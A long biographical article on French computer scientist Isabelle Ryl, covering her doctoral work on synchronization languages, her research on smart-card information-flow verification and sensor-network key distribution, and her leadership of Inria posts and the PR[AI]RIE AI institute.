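# Isabelle Ryl: computer scientist, Inria manager and director of PR[AI]RIE

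## Career in outline, and the doctorate on synchronizing parallel programs

Isabelle Ryl is a French computer scientist who co-founded and directs PR[AI]RIE, the PaRis Artificial Intelligence Research InstitutE. She earned her doctorate in Lille, in northern France, and worked there on the theory of parallel programs and then, in the POPS team, on smart cards and sensor networks. She then moved into research management. She has also published as Isabelle Simplot-Ryl.

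Her official biographies are short. The one with the most dates is a speaker page from an AI conference, RAISE Summit's *Isabelle Ryl*. Université PSL's *Isabelle Ryl*, from the Paris university that houses PR[AI]RIE, covers much of the same ground with fewer dates. Her thesis, *Langages de synchronisation* (1998), supplies the first line of this outline, and RAISE Summit's page supplies the other dates:

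- December 1998: doctorate in computer science at Lille
- Undated: professor of computer science, at the Université de Lille according to the French version of Université PSL's page
- Undated: director of the Paris research centre of Inria, the national computing institute
- Undated: deputy CEO of Inria for transfer and industrial partnerships
- 2011–2024: board member of Agoranov, a start-up incubator
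- 2014–2019: vice-president of Cap Digital, a French cluster for digital content and services
- June 2018–January 2021: member of the Innovation Council, which set priorities for French innovation policy
- From October 2018: director of PR[AI]RIE
- 2024: member of the French AI Commission when it reported to the government
- 2024: member of the expert group on the interim evaluation of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme
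- From January 2024: vice-president for AI at Université PSL

Sources disagree on the last date. Université PSL says the vice-presidency began in March 2024, and now gives her title as AI Advisor to the President. Both biographies list more than twelve years in various management positions at Inria, but neither gives a start date.

Ryl took her doctorate at the Université des Sciences et Technologies de Lille (Lille 1), which has since merged into the Université de Lille. She prepared her thesis in Lille 1's computer science laboratory, the LIFL (Laboratoire d'Informatique Fondamentale de Lille). Inria, France's national research institute for digital science and technology, has research centres in several regions. It is organised into project-teams, which it often shares with a university and the CNRS, the country's general public research organisation. A professor at Lille can therefore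 work in an Inria team without leaving the university.

### Writing down what may overlap

Ryl defended the thesis on 4 December 1998. Mireille Clerbout and Yves Roos, both of Lille 1, guided the work, and Sophie Tison chaired the jury. The reviewers were André Arnold of Bordeaux, Antoine Petit of the École normale supérieure de Cachan and Sheng Yu of the University of Western Ontario. Yu had co-authored the conjecture that Ryl refutes in the thesis.

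Ryl's doctorate applied formal language theory, the mathematics of sets of strings, to concurrency. She studied a notation that others had designed for programmers and did not build or measure a distributed system.

When several parts of a program run at the same time, they sometimes have to wait for each other, perhaps to pool intermediate results or to avoid writing to the same variable at once. Traditional tools such as semaphores (shared counters on which one process waits until another signals) require the programmer to scatter low-level instructions through the code. In the early 1990s the designers of ParC, a programming language for machines whose processors share one memory, tried having the programmer label blocks of code and write one formula over the labels, called a synchronization expression, at the head of the program.

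Ryl takes an example from the ParC designers. A hundred processes add up 10,000 integers, a hundred integers each. The processes can compute their partial sums in parallel, but only one at a time may add its result to the grand total. So the programmer labels the line that adds to the total `T` and writes `restrict (T*)` at the top, which means the executions of `T` must run one at a time, in any order.

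There are five operators:

- `a → b`: block `b` starts only after `a` has finished.
- `a ∥ b`: the two blocks may overlap in time.
- `a | b`: one of the two runs, but not both.
- `e & f`: the run must satisfy both expressions, `e` and `f`.
- `a*`: block `a` runs any number of times, one run after another.

The second operator allows parallel execution but does not require it, so running `a` and then `b` also satisfies `a ∥ b`. An important restriction is that the same label may not appear on both sides of `∥`.

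Reasoning about such formulas requires knowing exactly which runs each of them allows. Because blocks take time and it matters whether they overlap, each action `a` is split into two instantaneous events, a start `a_s` and an end `a_t` (t for termination). A common approach in concurrency theory instead treats every action as a single instantaneous event, so "in parallel" just means "in either order" and overlap can't be expressed. An execution record is a sequence of start and end events, and the synchronization language of an expression is the set of all records that the expression allows.

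For `a → b` there is exactly one record, `a_s a_t b_s b_t`. For `a ∥ b` there are six:

- `a_s a_t b_s b_t`
- `a_s b_s a_t b_t`
- `a_s b_s b_t a_t`
- `b_s a_s a_t b_t`
- `b_s a_s b_t a_t`
- `b_s b_t a_s a_t`

The first and last of these are the two sequential runs, and the blocks overlap in the other four.

Each operator corresponds to a standard operation on sets of strings: `→` to concatenation, `|` to union, `&` to intersection, `*` to repetition, and `∥` to the shuffle, which interleaves two strings in every possible way. All these operations preserve regularity, meaning that a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states) can recognize the resulting set. A compiler can therefore check whether two expressions mean the same thing. For example, `(a → b) ∥ c` and `((a ∥ c) → b) | (a → (b ∥ c))` look similar but differ in meaning, because only the first allows `c` to start before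 `a` and finish after `b`.

### The conjecture

Ryl's thesis is about whether, given a regular set of records, there is an expression that produces it. The reverse, going from an expression to its language, is easy. She also had a practical use in mind. Recordings of a distributed program's runs are long and hard to read, and a programmer looking for a bug would rather see a short formula that summarizes them.

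Yu and two colleagues had proposed an answer in terms of a rewriting system, that is, a set of rules for replacing one piece of a sequence by another. Their system, called R, has four kinds of rule, which hold for any distinct actions `a` and `b`:

1. `a_s b_s` may become `b_s a_s`.
2. `a_t b_t` may become `b_t a_t`.
3. `a_s b_t` may become `b_t a_s`, but not the reverse.
4. `a_t a_s b_t b_s` may become `b_t b_s a_t a_s`, with similar rules for larger groups of actions.

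In the record `a_s b_s a_t b_t`, the two blocks overlap. The middle pair, `b_s a_t`, is the start of one action followed by the end of another, so the third rule turns it into `a_t b_s`. The record is now `a_s a_t b_s b_t`, which is `a` followed by `b`. All six records of `a ∥ b` can be reached from the original record with the first three rules.

The third rule has to be one-way. Two blocks that are allowed to overlap may also run in sequence, but someone who sees only `a_s a_t b_s b_t` cannot tell whether the programmer wrote `a ∥ b` or `a → b`.

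The fourth rule is less intuitive. In the record `a_s b_s a_t a_s b_t b_s a_t b_t`, each block runs twice. The first `a` overlaps one `b`, and the second `a` overlaps both. The five operators cannot single out this pattern, because the tightest expression that allows it, `(a → a) ∥ (b → b)`, also allows the record in which the first `a` overlaps both. No series of simple swaps turns one record into the other, but the fourth rule does so in one step.

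A set of records is closed under R if applying the rules to its members produces only records in the set. It is an st-language if the starts and ends of each action alternate properly in its records. Guo, Salomaa and Yu (1996) showed that every synchronization language is closed under R, and conjectured that every regular st-language closed under R is a synchronization language.

### True for two actions, false for three

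Ryl first proves the conjecture for programs with only two labels. Every record over `a` and `b` is equivalent, under the reversible rules, to a chain of standard pieces: a lone `a`, a lone `b`, or a stretch in which several runs of `a` and several runs of `b` overlap as much as possible. A closed regular set can therefore be built from such pieces by union, concatenation and repetition, and Ryl gives an expression for each piece. Combining these gives an expression for the whole set, so the proof is also an algorithm. The resulting expression is rarely the shortest possible, and the one in her worked example runs to several lines. The construction never uses `&`, so two-label programs can do without that operator.

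With three labels the conjecture fails. Ryl's counterexample starts from this set:

`b_s (a_s a_t)* c_s b_t (a_s a_t)* c_t`

Block `b` starts, `a` runs some number of times, `c` starts, `b` ends, `a` runs some more, and `c` ends. Any number of `a`s can run during each of `b` and `c`, but no single `a` overlaps both. Closing the set under R does not change this, because each early `a` ends before `c` starts, each late `a` starts after `b` ends, and no simple swap can move a start to the left past an end. The fourth rule could make that move, but it needs an action that ends and starts again on each side, and `b` and `c` each run only once. So the closed set is a regular st-language that meets every condition of the conjecture.

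No expression can produce the original set. None of its records splits into complete stretches, because `b` is still open when `c` starts and `c` stays open to the end. Sequence and repetition therefore can't produce these records, and the expression must use `∥` at some point. But all the runs of `a` carry the same label, and that label can stand on only one side of `∥`. If `a` is on the same side as `b`, `c` can start earlier and overlap an `a` that runs during `b`. If `a` is on the same side as `c`, `b` can end later. If `b` and `c` are together and `a` is on the other side, `a` can go anywhere. In all three cases, the expression also allows records outside the set, in which an `a` overlaps both `b` and `c`.

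Most of the technical work in the refutation goes into ruling out the possibility that two expressions joined by `&` let in different unwanted records, so that each excludes what the other admits. Ryl shows that once the two groups of `a`s are large enough, every synchronization language that contains the wanted record must also contain one particular unwanted record. This record is the same for every such language, so intersecting two of them does not remove it. Because a finite automaton has limited memory, past a certain group size it can track the number of `a`s before `c` and during `c` only in fixed cycles. It must therefore also accept records with a whole batch of `a`s shifted from the first group to the second. The swap rules then move all but one of the batch back.

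The same example refutes half of a second conjecture by the same three people. They had conjectured that the synchronization languages are exactly the closures under R of st-languages that have a regular expression in which every repeated part consists of complete actions. Ryl's starting set is such an st-language, but its closure is not a synchronization language. She refutes the other half with a separate example on four actions.

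*Partial characterization of synchronization languages* (Ryl, Roos and Clerbout, 1997) had announced the refutation of the main conjecture the year before, so Yu had already read it before reviewing it.

### No rewriting system will do

R lacks some necessary rules. Ryl gives a record on three actions from which R fails to generate the smallest synchronization language containing that record, even though the language is finite. R fails because it handles any two actions correctly on their own but cannot always combine the results.

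Her extended system, R', turns a record `u` into a record `v` exactly when, for every pair of actions, R turns `u` into `v` once the events of all other actions are deleted from both. This amounts to an infinite list of rules, which is awkward to work with, so Ryl also constructs a finite system that does the same job by attaching small memory marks to the events.

With R' the finite case comes out right: a finite st-language is a synchronization language if and only if it is closed under R'. There is again an algorithm. Given the record `a_s c_s a_t b_s c_t d_s b_t d_t`, one looks at the six pairs of actions. Three are in sequence (`a → b`, `a → d` and `c → d`) and the other three overlap. Joining the six constraints with `&` and dropping the redundant ones leaves

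`((a → b) ∥ (c → d)) & ((a → d) ∥ b* ∥ c*)`

In words, `b` waits for `a`, and `d` waits for both `a` and `c`.

Ryl considers the finite case quite sufficient for debugging, since any collection of recorded runs is finite. That seems right in the sense that a suitable expression exists, but it may be hard to read. The method starts with one constraint per pair of actions, so fifty labelled blocks would give 1,225 constraints before simplification, and the thesis has no general procedure for simplifying expressions.

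For infinite languages R' fails too, because the old counterexample is also closed under R'. Ryl then proves that with more than two actions every other rewriting system fails as well, whether it has finitely or infinitely many rules. If some system S worked, every synchronization language would be closed under S. For any single record, the set of everything R' can produce from it is a synchronization language, so applying S to the record cannot produce anything outside that set. Any st-language closed under R' is therefore also closed under S. But the counterexample is closed under R' and is not a synchronization language, so S would wrongly accept it.

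This theorem is the strongest negative result in the thesis. The 1997 refutation had left open whether R could be repaired, and the theorem rules out repairing it with better rewriting rules alone.

### What renaming recovers

Salomaa and Yu had meanwhile changed the notation. Their generalized expressions allow the same label on both sides of `∥`, though two runs of the same block still never overlap. The counterexample is then easy to write as `(b → a*) ∥ (a* → c)`. Under this more precise notation, the fourth rule of R is no longer valid, and only the three swap rules remain. Salomaa and Yu conjectured that a regular st-language is a generalized synchronization language exactly when it is closed under those three rules. They proved this for finite languages, and Ryl gives a shorter proof of that case.

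In her own approach to the general case, Ryl starts from the fact that the counterexample causes trouble because both groups of runs are called `a`. If the first group is called `a1` and the second `a2`, an ordinary synchronization expression suffices, and erasing the numbers afterwards gives back the original set. Ryl calls this kind of relabelling an st-morphism. It replaces each action with an action, start for start and end for end, and discards any record in which starts and ends no longer alternate.

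With relabelling allowed, she obtains the exact criterion that was missing before. A regular st-language is the image of a synchronization language under an st-morphism if and only if it is closed under the three swap rules. The criterion is decidable, because one can check closure under such swaps on the smallest automaton that recognizes the language. Ordinary and generalized expressions give the same family of images.

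The proof is much more complicated than the idea. The main obstacle is the one-way rule, because most of the available theory deals with swaps that work in both directions. Ryl gets around this by colouring the events, with two sets of three colours for each pair of actions, so that two-way swaps on the coloured events produce the right records once the colours are removed. She can then use a theorem of Wiesław Zielonka, which provides an automaton made of local components for every regular language closed under two-way swaps. She modifies that automaton until it splits into simple sequences, then reassembles the language from them. In the last part of the chapter, she extends the colouring method beyond synchronization to one-way swap rules in general.

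### Publication and the question left open

Two journal articles came out of this work. "Synchronization Languages" (Clerbout, Roos and Ryl, 1999), published in *Theoretical Computer Science*, was already in press when she defended. "Synchronization languages and rewriting systems" (Ryl, Roos and Clerbout, 2003) appeared in *Information and Computation*. The year 2003 comes from a mathematical catalogue and may well be too late, as the article's identifier contains the year 2000.

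Ryl thought Salomaa and Yu's conjecture about generalized expressions was false, but her thesis does not settle it. She proposed a candidate counterexample in which runs of `b` that may overlap three `a`s alternate, without limit, with runs of `b` that may overlap only one. She had neither found an expression for it nor proved that none exists. Her theorem on relabelling allows a cleaner form of the question, which asks whether relabelling a generalized synchronization language always produces another one. She expected this version to be easier to settle because it does not require constructing an expression for a given language, which is often the hardest step.

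It is not clear that anyone has settled it. Salomaa and Yu's 1999 paper, *Synchronization Expressions and Languages*, surveys the characterization results for both versions of the notation. Kai Salomaa's *Publications 1995-99* lists two more papers on synchronization expressions, from 1998 and 1999, but neither title indicates a solution. No later proof or refutation has turned up.

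## Research in Lille on smart cards and sensor networks

By June 2008 Ryl was a professor at IUT-A, one of Lille 1's institutes for short technical degrees, according to *System and networking for portable objects proved to be safe* (2008), her slides for a joint seminar of Inria and the DGA, France's defence procurement agency. She was still a professor at Lille 1 in September 2010, when she reviewed Séré's thesis on protecting smart cards, *Tissage de contremesures pour machines virtuelles embarquées* (2010).

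Between the doctorate and a professorship, French academics normally hold a lectureship and then obtain the habilitation, a qualification for supervising doctoral students. Ryl's official biographies don't give dates for either step, and no other dated record of them has been found.

The computer science bibliography dblp lists 37 of her publications, from 1997 to 2013, under the name *Isabelle Simplot-Ryl*. (It dates the second journal article from her thesis to 2001, not 2003.) Her subject changed over this period. In 2005 and 2006 she published on contracts for software components with Arnaud Bailly and Mireille Clerbout, one of her former thesis supervisors. From 2005 she also wrote with Gilles Grimaud about operating systems for small devices. Her work at POPS combined contracts and small devices.

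### The POPS team

POPS ("Portable Objects Proved to be Safe") was a project-team shared by Inria, the university and the CNRS, and David Simplot-Ryl headed it. In June 2008 it had seven permanent members, including Ryl, as well as six PhD students and an engineer. They worked on bank cards, SIM cards and wireless sensors.

Ryl's slides describe the typical hardware: a processor of 8 to 32 bits, 1 KB of working memory, 64 KB of rewritable storage and 128 KB of permanent storage, with little electrical power. Such devices were also becoming open, so their owners could add programs after the manufacturer had issued them. A bank card might receive an airline's loyalty program years later, from a company the bank had never dealt with. The card then has to check the new program's safety itself, since it may be in a hostile environment with no trusted system available to do the check.

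### Contracts that a card can check

The POPS team did the hard part of the analysis off the card. It borrowed the idea from Eva Rose's lightweight bytecode verification, which lets smart cards check that Java programs use data types correctly. Rose's method works because checking a result is easier than finding it. POPS extended the approach to other properties, including how secret data moves through a program and how long the program can take to run.

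The scheme works in five steps:

1. The developer compiles the program into Java bytecode, the instructions that a Java device executes.
2. On an ordinary computer, a program called the prover analyses the bytecode and computes a contract for each method (a method is a named procedure in a Java class). For secrecy, the contract lists every path that data can take through the method.
3. The prover adds the contracts to the class files, along with some intermediate results that serve as a proof.
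4. When the card loads a class, a small verifier on the card goes through each method once and checks its contract against the code.
5. The verifier compares the new contracts with those already on the card. If they fit, it keeps them, discards the proof and lets the program run. Otherwise it rejects the class.

The prover needs repeated passes because methods can call themselves or each other, so one method's contract may depend on a contract that does not exist yet. It starts by assuming that no method does anything, analyses them all, and repeats the analysis with the improved contracts until they stop changing.

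Loops cause the same difficulty inside a method. The prover keeps a description of what each variable may contain, but at the top of a loop this depends on what happens later in the loop. The prover therefore repeats its analysis until the description stops changing, then stores the final version in the class file. The verifier reads the code only once, so it takes time proportional to the code's length. When it reaches an instruction that the program can jump to, it checks that its own description is compatible with the stored one, and continues from there. The card doesn't have to trust whoever ran the prover, because a false proof fails this check.

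### Dynamic loading and inheritance

A conventional analysis examines the whole program to work out which method calls which, but an open card never has the whole program. Java also loads classes one at a time, so a new class may call a method that has not been loaded yet. Such a class comes with a provisional contract for the missing method, and the verifier later checks the real method against it. If two classes come with different provisional contracts for the same method, the card keeps only what both allow.

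Inheritance adds a further problem, because subclasses of a Java class can replace its methods, and a call does not always determine which version will run. Ghindici's doctoral thesis, *Information flow analysis for embedded systems* (2008), which Ryl directed with Grimaud as co-director, gives the example of a card whose programs encrypt data by calling a method of the class `Cipher`. The object they use may belong to any subclass of `Cipher`, including one written after the card has checked all the existing programs.

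The prover therefore computes two contracts for each method. The exact contract covers the method's own code, and the global contract covers that code and all known replacements in subclasses. The analysis of a caller uses the global contract unless the prover can determine exactly which version will run. In the example, the two existing encryption methods move data from an input buffer to an output buffer and nowhere else. A malicious subclass also copies the input to a variable that other programs can read. The global contract does not include this extra path, so the card rejects the subclass without analysing the older programs again.

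This makes the approach somewhat less flexible, because it also rejects legitimate subclasses that do more than the global contract allows. A developer can loosen the global contract in advance, but then the analysis of every caller has to account for behaviour that may never occur.

### The loyalty-card leak

Ghindici defended the thesis before a jury chaired by Clerbout on 4 December 2008, ten years to the day after Ryl defended hers. The thesis is mainly about information-flow analysis. Passwords and access rights control which program may read a secret, but not what the program then does with it.

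The main example also appears in Ghindici and Simplot-Ryl's *On Practical Information Flow Policies for Java-Enabled Multiapplication Smart Cards*, from the same year. In it, one card carries four loyalty programs, for the airlines FlyFrance and FlyMaroc, the car-rental firm MHz and the hotel Illtone. FlyFrance, MHz and Illtone are partners and share points. FlyMaroc is FlyFrance's rival but has its own agreement with MHz to give MHz's gold customers a discount.

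FlyFrance tells MHz how many miles a customer has. MHz adds these to its own points and grants gold status if the total is high enough. FlyMaroc asks MHz for the customer's status and sets the discount to 20 if it is gold. FlyMaroc has then learned something about the customer's dealings with FlyFrance, although each company has communicated only with companies it has an agreement with.

Information about the number of miles leaks into FlyMaroc through the condition "if the status is gold", even though no program copies the number there. Anyone who sees the discount can infer the status. The contracts have to record such implicit flows as well as direct copies.

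Banning every flow from secret to public data would stop the leak, but the usual rule does not distinguish one company's secrets from another's. Ghindici and Ryl therefore designed a small language for stating who may share with whom, with rules such as `FlyFrance shares with MHz`. Sharing is neither mutual nor automatically passed on. If FlyFrance shares with MHz, MHz may share only with programs that FlyFrance also trusts.

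In this case the contract of FlyMaroc's discount method contains a flow from MHz's secret data to FlyMaroc's public data. The check fails because FlyMaroc is not on MHz's list. The rules are separate from the code, so a company can change them without anyone repeating the analysis. That seems the most practical part of the design, because commercial agreements change more often than the programs on a card.

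### What the check costs

Ghindici ran the prover and the verifier on eight Java programs, and the same measurements appear in Ryl's slides. Pacap, an electronic purse with two loyalty programs, was the closest of the eight to a real card application. It has 15 classes and 92 methods.

| Pacap | Prover | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 7.5 s | 0.385 s |
| Average memory | 6.62 KB | 1.01 KB |
| Peak memory | 92.84 KB | 6.01 KB |

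The verifier needs about a fifteenth of the prover's peak memory and a twentieth of its time, so splitting the work is clearly worthwhile. It is less clear whether the verifier would run on the cards the team designed it for. Ghindici took the measurements on a PC with a 2.13 GHz processor and 1 GB of memory, so the 385 milliseconds don't show how long the delay would be on a card. The hardware in Ryl's slides has 1 KB of working memory, but the verifier's peak was above 2 KB on all eight programs and six times the card's memory on Pacap. The verifier would have run more easily on a mobile phone, which the thesis also considers.

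Storage is a smaller problem. The Pacap class files grow from 26.8 to 52.0 KB, but most of the addition is proof, which the card discards after checking it. The contracts the card keeps equal about 18% of the original files' size, or roughly 5 KB out of 64 KB of rewritable storage.

The delay occurs only once, when the card loads the program. Over the eight programs, loading and running took about three times as long with the check as without it. For Pacap, the time rose about thirteenfold, from 30 to 402 milliseconds.

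Tracking implicit flows accounts for much of the memory use and contract size. When Ghindici left them out, the verifier's peak memory on Pacap fell to 3.19 KB, and across all eight programs the contracts shrank from 12.5% to 4.1% of the original file size. But a verifier that ignored implicit flows would miss the FlyMaroc leak, so leaving them out is not worthwhile.

The tools did find a subtle leak in Pacap. The purse warns subscribers when its transaction log is about to be overwritten. One of the two loyalty programs pays for this warning and, on receiving it, requests the other's balance. The other program can then infer that the log is full without paying. Earlier analyses had also found this leak, but they assumed that all the programs were known in advance.

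For a card that takes code from several companies, catching leaks like these seems worth a single delay at loading and a few kilobytes of storage. The need for working memory is the serious weakness.

The analysis also does not cover secrets that someone could infer from the card's timing or power consumption, and it ignores some run-time errors. It cannot prevent physical attacks of the kind in Séré's thesis, in which an attacker disturbs the chip while a program is running and changes what the program does, even though it has already passed the check.

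Ghindici also had not proved the verifier's method correct. The thesis includes a full proof that a second, more precise analysis detects every flow of the kinds it covers. Ghindici expected the card version to be a simplified form of this analysis, but left proving that to future work.

Ryl continued this line of research in SFINCS, a project on information flow that the French research agency ANR funded with 445,124 euros over 36 months. The agency's page, *Securing Flow of INformation for Computing pervasive Systems*, lists her as coordinator. *SFINCS*, the project page of VERIMAG, a Grenoble laboratory that took part, dates the project to 2008–2011 and describes the theory of information flow as rich but little used in industry. The partners meant to find out why through case studies from mobile telephony and distance selling.

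### Sharing keys among sensors

The other half of the team's work was on wireless sensor networks, in which many small battery-powered nodes measure something and pass the data along by radio. Anyone nearby can listen in or inject false messages, so neighbouring nodes need to encrypt what they send each other. In her slides, Ryl rules out public-key cryptography, which would let nodes agree on a secret without already sharing one, because it takes too much computation. The nodes must therefore carry secret keys from the start.

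If all the nodes carry the same key, an attacker who captures one of them can read everything. Key predistribution avoids this. The operator creates a pool of k keys and gives each node n keys chosen at random from the pool. Two neighbours can communicate securely if they have at least one key in common.

The probability of this follows from a standard counting argument, which is not Ryl's. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. Once the first node has its n keys, the second has C(k, n) possible sets. Only C(k−n, n) of these avoid all the first node's keys, so

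`P(shared key) = 1 − C(k−n, n) / C(k, n)`

With 10 keys in the pool and 3 in each node, there are 120 possible sets of keys, of which 35 have nothing in common with the first node's. The probability that two nodes share a key is therefore 1 − 35/120, or about 71%. That is often enough, because a node that shares no key with one neighbour can send its messages through another. A node with five neighbours has only about a 0.2% chance of sharing a key with none of them.

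Two nodes always share a key if each holds more than half the pool (2n > k). With a pool of 10, for example, two nodes holding 6 keys each would need 12 different keys to have none in common. But giving each node more keys weakens security. An attacker who captures a node with 6 of the 10 keys has a 60% chance of being able to read a link that uses one randomly chosen key, compared with 30% when each node has 3.

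Erasing unused keys reduces this risk. Suppose a node starts with keys 2, 5 and 9, and after contacting its neighbours it uses only key 5. It then deletes the other two, so an attacker who captures it later gets one key instead of three. The protection is partial because other nodes may still be using key 5. An attacker who captures the node before it finishes contacting its neighbours also gets all three keys.

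Erasure also makes it harder to add sensors later, because the old nodes may have deleted the keys that the new ones hold. The team gave successive batches of sensors overlapping pools of keys, and chose which keys to delete so that each neighbourhood as a whole kept its set. The team also studied when such a network stays connected. Classical results on random graphs apply to graphs in which any two points can be linked, but a radio reaches only nearby nodes, so the team extended those results to networks where only nodes within a fixed distance can be linked.

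The slides present these contributions as the team's. Ryl contributed directly to at least some of the work, since dblp lists a 2006 paper by her and David Simplot-Ryl on key distribution across several deployments.

### An article in an AI journal

Most of her later papers in dblp are about sensor networks, including how to locate sensors with moving beacons and how to save energy by estimating measurements. The last dates from 2013, and her later career was in management.

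She also has an article in the French AI journal *Revue d'intelligence artificielle* (volume 18, pages 169–193). Its title and co-authors remain unidentified, and dblp does not list it. Publication there is weak evidence of earlier work on AI, because AI journals also publish papers on logic and on systems of communicating programs, both close to what Ryl was already doing. None of her 37 titles in dblp mentions AI or machine learning. That list is evidently incomplete, but nothing found so far shows that she had a research record in AI before she became director of an AI institute.

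## Management at Inria and the direction of PR[AI]RIE

Ryl's biographies mention twelve or more years in management at Inria, but it is not clear when they began. Taken literally, RAISE Summit's wording places all twelve before October 2018. That would mean she started in 2006, yet in June 2008 she was still a professor presenting the POPS team's research. The count more likely runs up to March 2024, when she took a post at Université PSL, which would mean she moved into management by early 2012 at the latest. She still appeared under Inria's name in November 2022, in Cap Digital's audio interview *Qu'est-ce que le DIM AI4IDF ?* (2022).

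### Two posts at Inria

Ryl had done her own research in Lille before she directed Inria's Paris research centre, one of the institute's regional centres. The Paris centre dates from 1967, when Inria's forerunner IRIA opened at Rocquencourt, outside the city. According to Université PSL, the centre later took the name Paris-Rocquencourt, opened a Paris office in 2009 and moved to Paris in 2016. The title "director of the Paris research centre" might therefore mean she served after the move, but a biographer could just as easily have used the newer name for an earlier term.

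Her other post, deputy CEO for transfer and industrial partnerships, was national. Transfer means getting research results into commercial use, for example through contracts with companies or through start-ups. It was a priority for Bruno Sportisse, who became chief executive in June 2018 and had headed transfer from 2008 to 2012. WebTimeMedias reported that he promised to continue the support for start-ups that Antoine Petit, an earlier head of Inria, had started. Inria was also becoming the operator of the government's national plan for AI research.

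No dated announcement of either appointment has turned up, nor any account by Inria of what Ryl changed in either post.

It is equally unclear what she did as a vice-president of the Cap Digital cluster from 2014 to 2019. But the cluster, the incubator Agoranov and the transfer post all involved dealing with companies, and PR[AI]RIE needed corporate funding from the start.

### How PR[AI]RIE came about

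On 29 March 2018, President Emmanuel Macron presented France's AI strategy, which centred on research. The French Ministry of Higher Education and Research described a national programme coordinated by Inria, with a network of institutes in four or five places and individual chairs to attract leading researchers.

A week later Czech Technical University in Prague (2018), one of PR[AI]RIE's foreign partners, reported that PR[AI]RIE would be the first of the new institutes. Université PSL, Inria and the CNRS were setting it up with eleven companies: Amazon, Criteo, Facebook, Faurecia, Google, Microsoft, NAVER LABS, Nokia Bell Labs, PSA, SUEZ and Valeo. The other foreign partners included New York University, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Mila in Montreal and the Turing Institute in London. The founders aimed to make PR[AI]RIE the world leader in AI within five years and promised to make its basic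 research freely available to scientists everywhere. Groupe PSA, the first carmaker to join, said it was interested because it expected AI to change the car industry.

The institute still had to win a competition for the 3IA label when Ryl became director in October 2018. The government had announced the call on 25 July, and in November it shortlisted projects from Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse. An international jury led by Aude Billard of the École polytechnique fédérale de Lausanne then examined the detailed plans and recommended all four. The French government announced the result on 24 April 2019 in *Lancement de 4 Instituts Interdisciplinaires d'Intelligence Artificielle (3IA)* (2019), which listed health, transport and the environment as PR[AI]RIE's fields of application.

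Five of the thirteen jurors worked for organisations that PR[AI]RIE had counted among its partners or backers in 2018. They were Martial Hébert (Carnegie Mellon), Michael Jordan and Stuart Russell (Berkeley), Joëlle Pineau (Facebook) and Kate Crawford (Microsoft and New York University). Some overlap is hard to avoid when an institute signs up so much of the field in advance. The jury accepted every shortlisted project, but the government did not explain in its announcement how the jury handled the overlap.

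The label ran for an initial four years. The state put up 75 million euros for the four institutes together. The public partners as a group had to contribute at least as much, as did the private partners, bringing the government's stated total to at least 225 million. The government did not publish PR[AI]RIE's share in the announcement. The jury was to review the institutes after two years, and the state could then adjust their funding.

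By the time of the award, Institut Pasteur and the Université de Paris had joined the consortium's three academic founders. The list of companies no longer included Criteo but now included DeepMind, Engie, GE Healthcare, Idemia, Pfizer and Sanofi. When the institute officially opened on 2 October 2019, Uber had replaced Sanofi, so there were still sixteen companies.

In the press release from PRAIRIE (2019) for the opening, Ryl said that the partners were very different but shared the aim of advancing knowledge of AI "with a real impact on society". She also said that PR[AI]RIE would work with the other 3IA institutes and with DATAIA and SCAI, two AI institutes in the Paris region without the 3IA label.

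### Chairs, companies and teaching

A chair at PR[AI]RIE is a research grant, and its holder keeps an existing post at one of the partner institutions. Institut Curie's *The PR[AI]RIE institute, specializing in AI, obtains an endowment of €75 million* (2024) reports that each chair brings up to 500,000 euros, which the holder can spend on doctoral students and postdocs. Researchers normally have to apply for such money project by project, so a chair often saves them several months. In return, chair holders agree to teach more. Fellows, who rank below them, get no direct funding but can apply to the institute's internal calls.

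PRAIRIE also has a junior version of the chair, called a "springboard". PRAIRIE's *Chairs* describes the institute as a core of researchers with a proven record in AI, joined by promising young scientists on springboards. In October 2019 it had 36 chairs and 9 springboards. An undated PRAIRIE count, apparently from 2024, lists 48 chair holders, 79 doctoral students, 38 postdocs, 13 industry partners and four master's programmes.

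The companies help fund the institute and take part in its applied research. No published figure shows how much each has paid or what it received in return, a gap that matters for an institute whose backers include Google, Meta and Microsoft.

Inria hosted PR[AI]RIE at first. Ryl was its director, and the CNRS named Jean Ponce of the École normale supérieure as its scientific director. Ponce might naturally have led on research topics and Ryl on partners, money and organisation, but no published rules for this division have been found. It is also unclear who decides which researchers receive chairs. The firmest evidence of Ryl's responsibilities is the institute's second application for state funding, in 2023, which named her as the person in charge of the project.

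PR[AI]RIE shared some of its work with other institutes. ActuIA lists a robotics workshop with the Toulouse institute in October 2019, a winter school on AI and health in January 2021, and a yearly summer school with Grenoble that began in 2019. By 2022 Ryl was also coordinating DIM AI4IDF, the Paris region's AI research programme.

The institute's own achievements are harder to assess. PRAIRIE announced in March 2020 that two of its chair holders, Francis Bach and Olivier Gascuel, had been elected to the Academy of Sciences. The institute had won its label less than a year earlier, so the elections must reflect their previous work. A European Research Council grant to Umut Simsekli, a springboard researcher, is somewhat better evidence. PRAIRIE describes his project as a mathematical theory of how deep-learning algorithms behave. The grant is for researchers two to seven years past their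 doctorate, the same group that springboards are for.

The clearest example of research funded by PR[AI]RIE is a statistical model that predicts whether a cancer patient will respond to immunotherapy. Nicolas Captier, a doctoral student at Institut Curie, helped build it. According to PR[AI]RIE, the model combines clinical records, scans, images of tumour slices and genetic data. The institute shared the cost with the cancer charity ARC, and the first results appeared in *Nature Communications*.

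### What the state auditors found

France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, has examined the 3IA scheme twice. Its first evaluation, in April 2023, was fairly positive. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), also by the Cour, recalls the main findings: the priority given to research had kept France from falling behind, and the institutes had begun to organise a field that universities had not previously treated as a discipline. But the centres needed to work together more, and the state needed to explain how the 3IA institutes' role differed from that of centres without the label. The auditors also considered four years of funding too short.

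The 2025 report is more critical of how the state set up the institutes:

- The jury looked at the quality of each project more than the long-term strength of the institutions behind it. This may have led it to pass over major universities such as Paris-Saclay.
- The institutes won their labels in April 2019, signed their agreements in summer 2020 and only really got going in 2021. Their research plans risked being out of date by then.
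- What would happen after the first grant remained uncertain for a long time, and the auditors call the process that settled it long and erratic.

In the Assemblée nationale parliamentary question *Modèle économique de l'institut 3IA*, a deputy warned that universities and companies could not commit to hiring or budgets without knowing what would happen after December 2023. The question concerned the Nice institute, but PR[AI]RIE was on the same timetable.

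In the state's defence, the Cour des comptes attributes part of the delay to careful evaluation, which involved several rounds of exchanges between applicants and officials. The state also provided bridging money so that the institutes could keep working, and it acted on one recommendation from 2023 by giving all the funded centres the same status.

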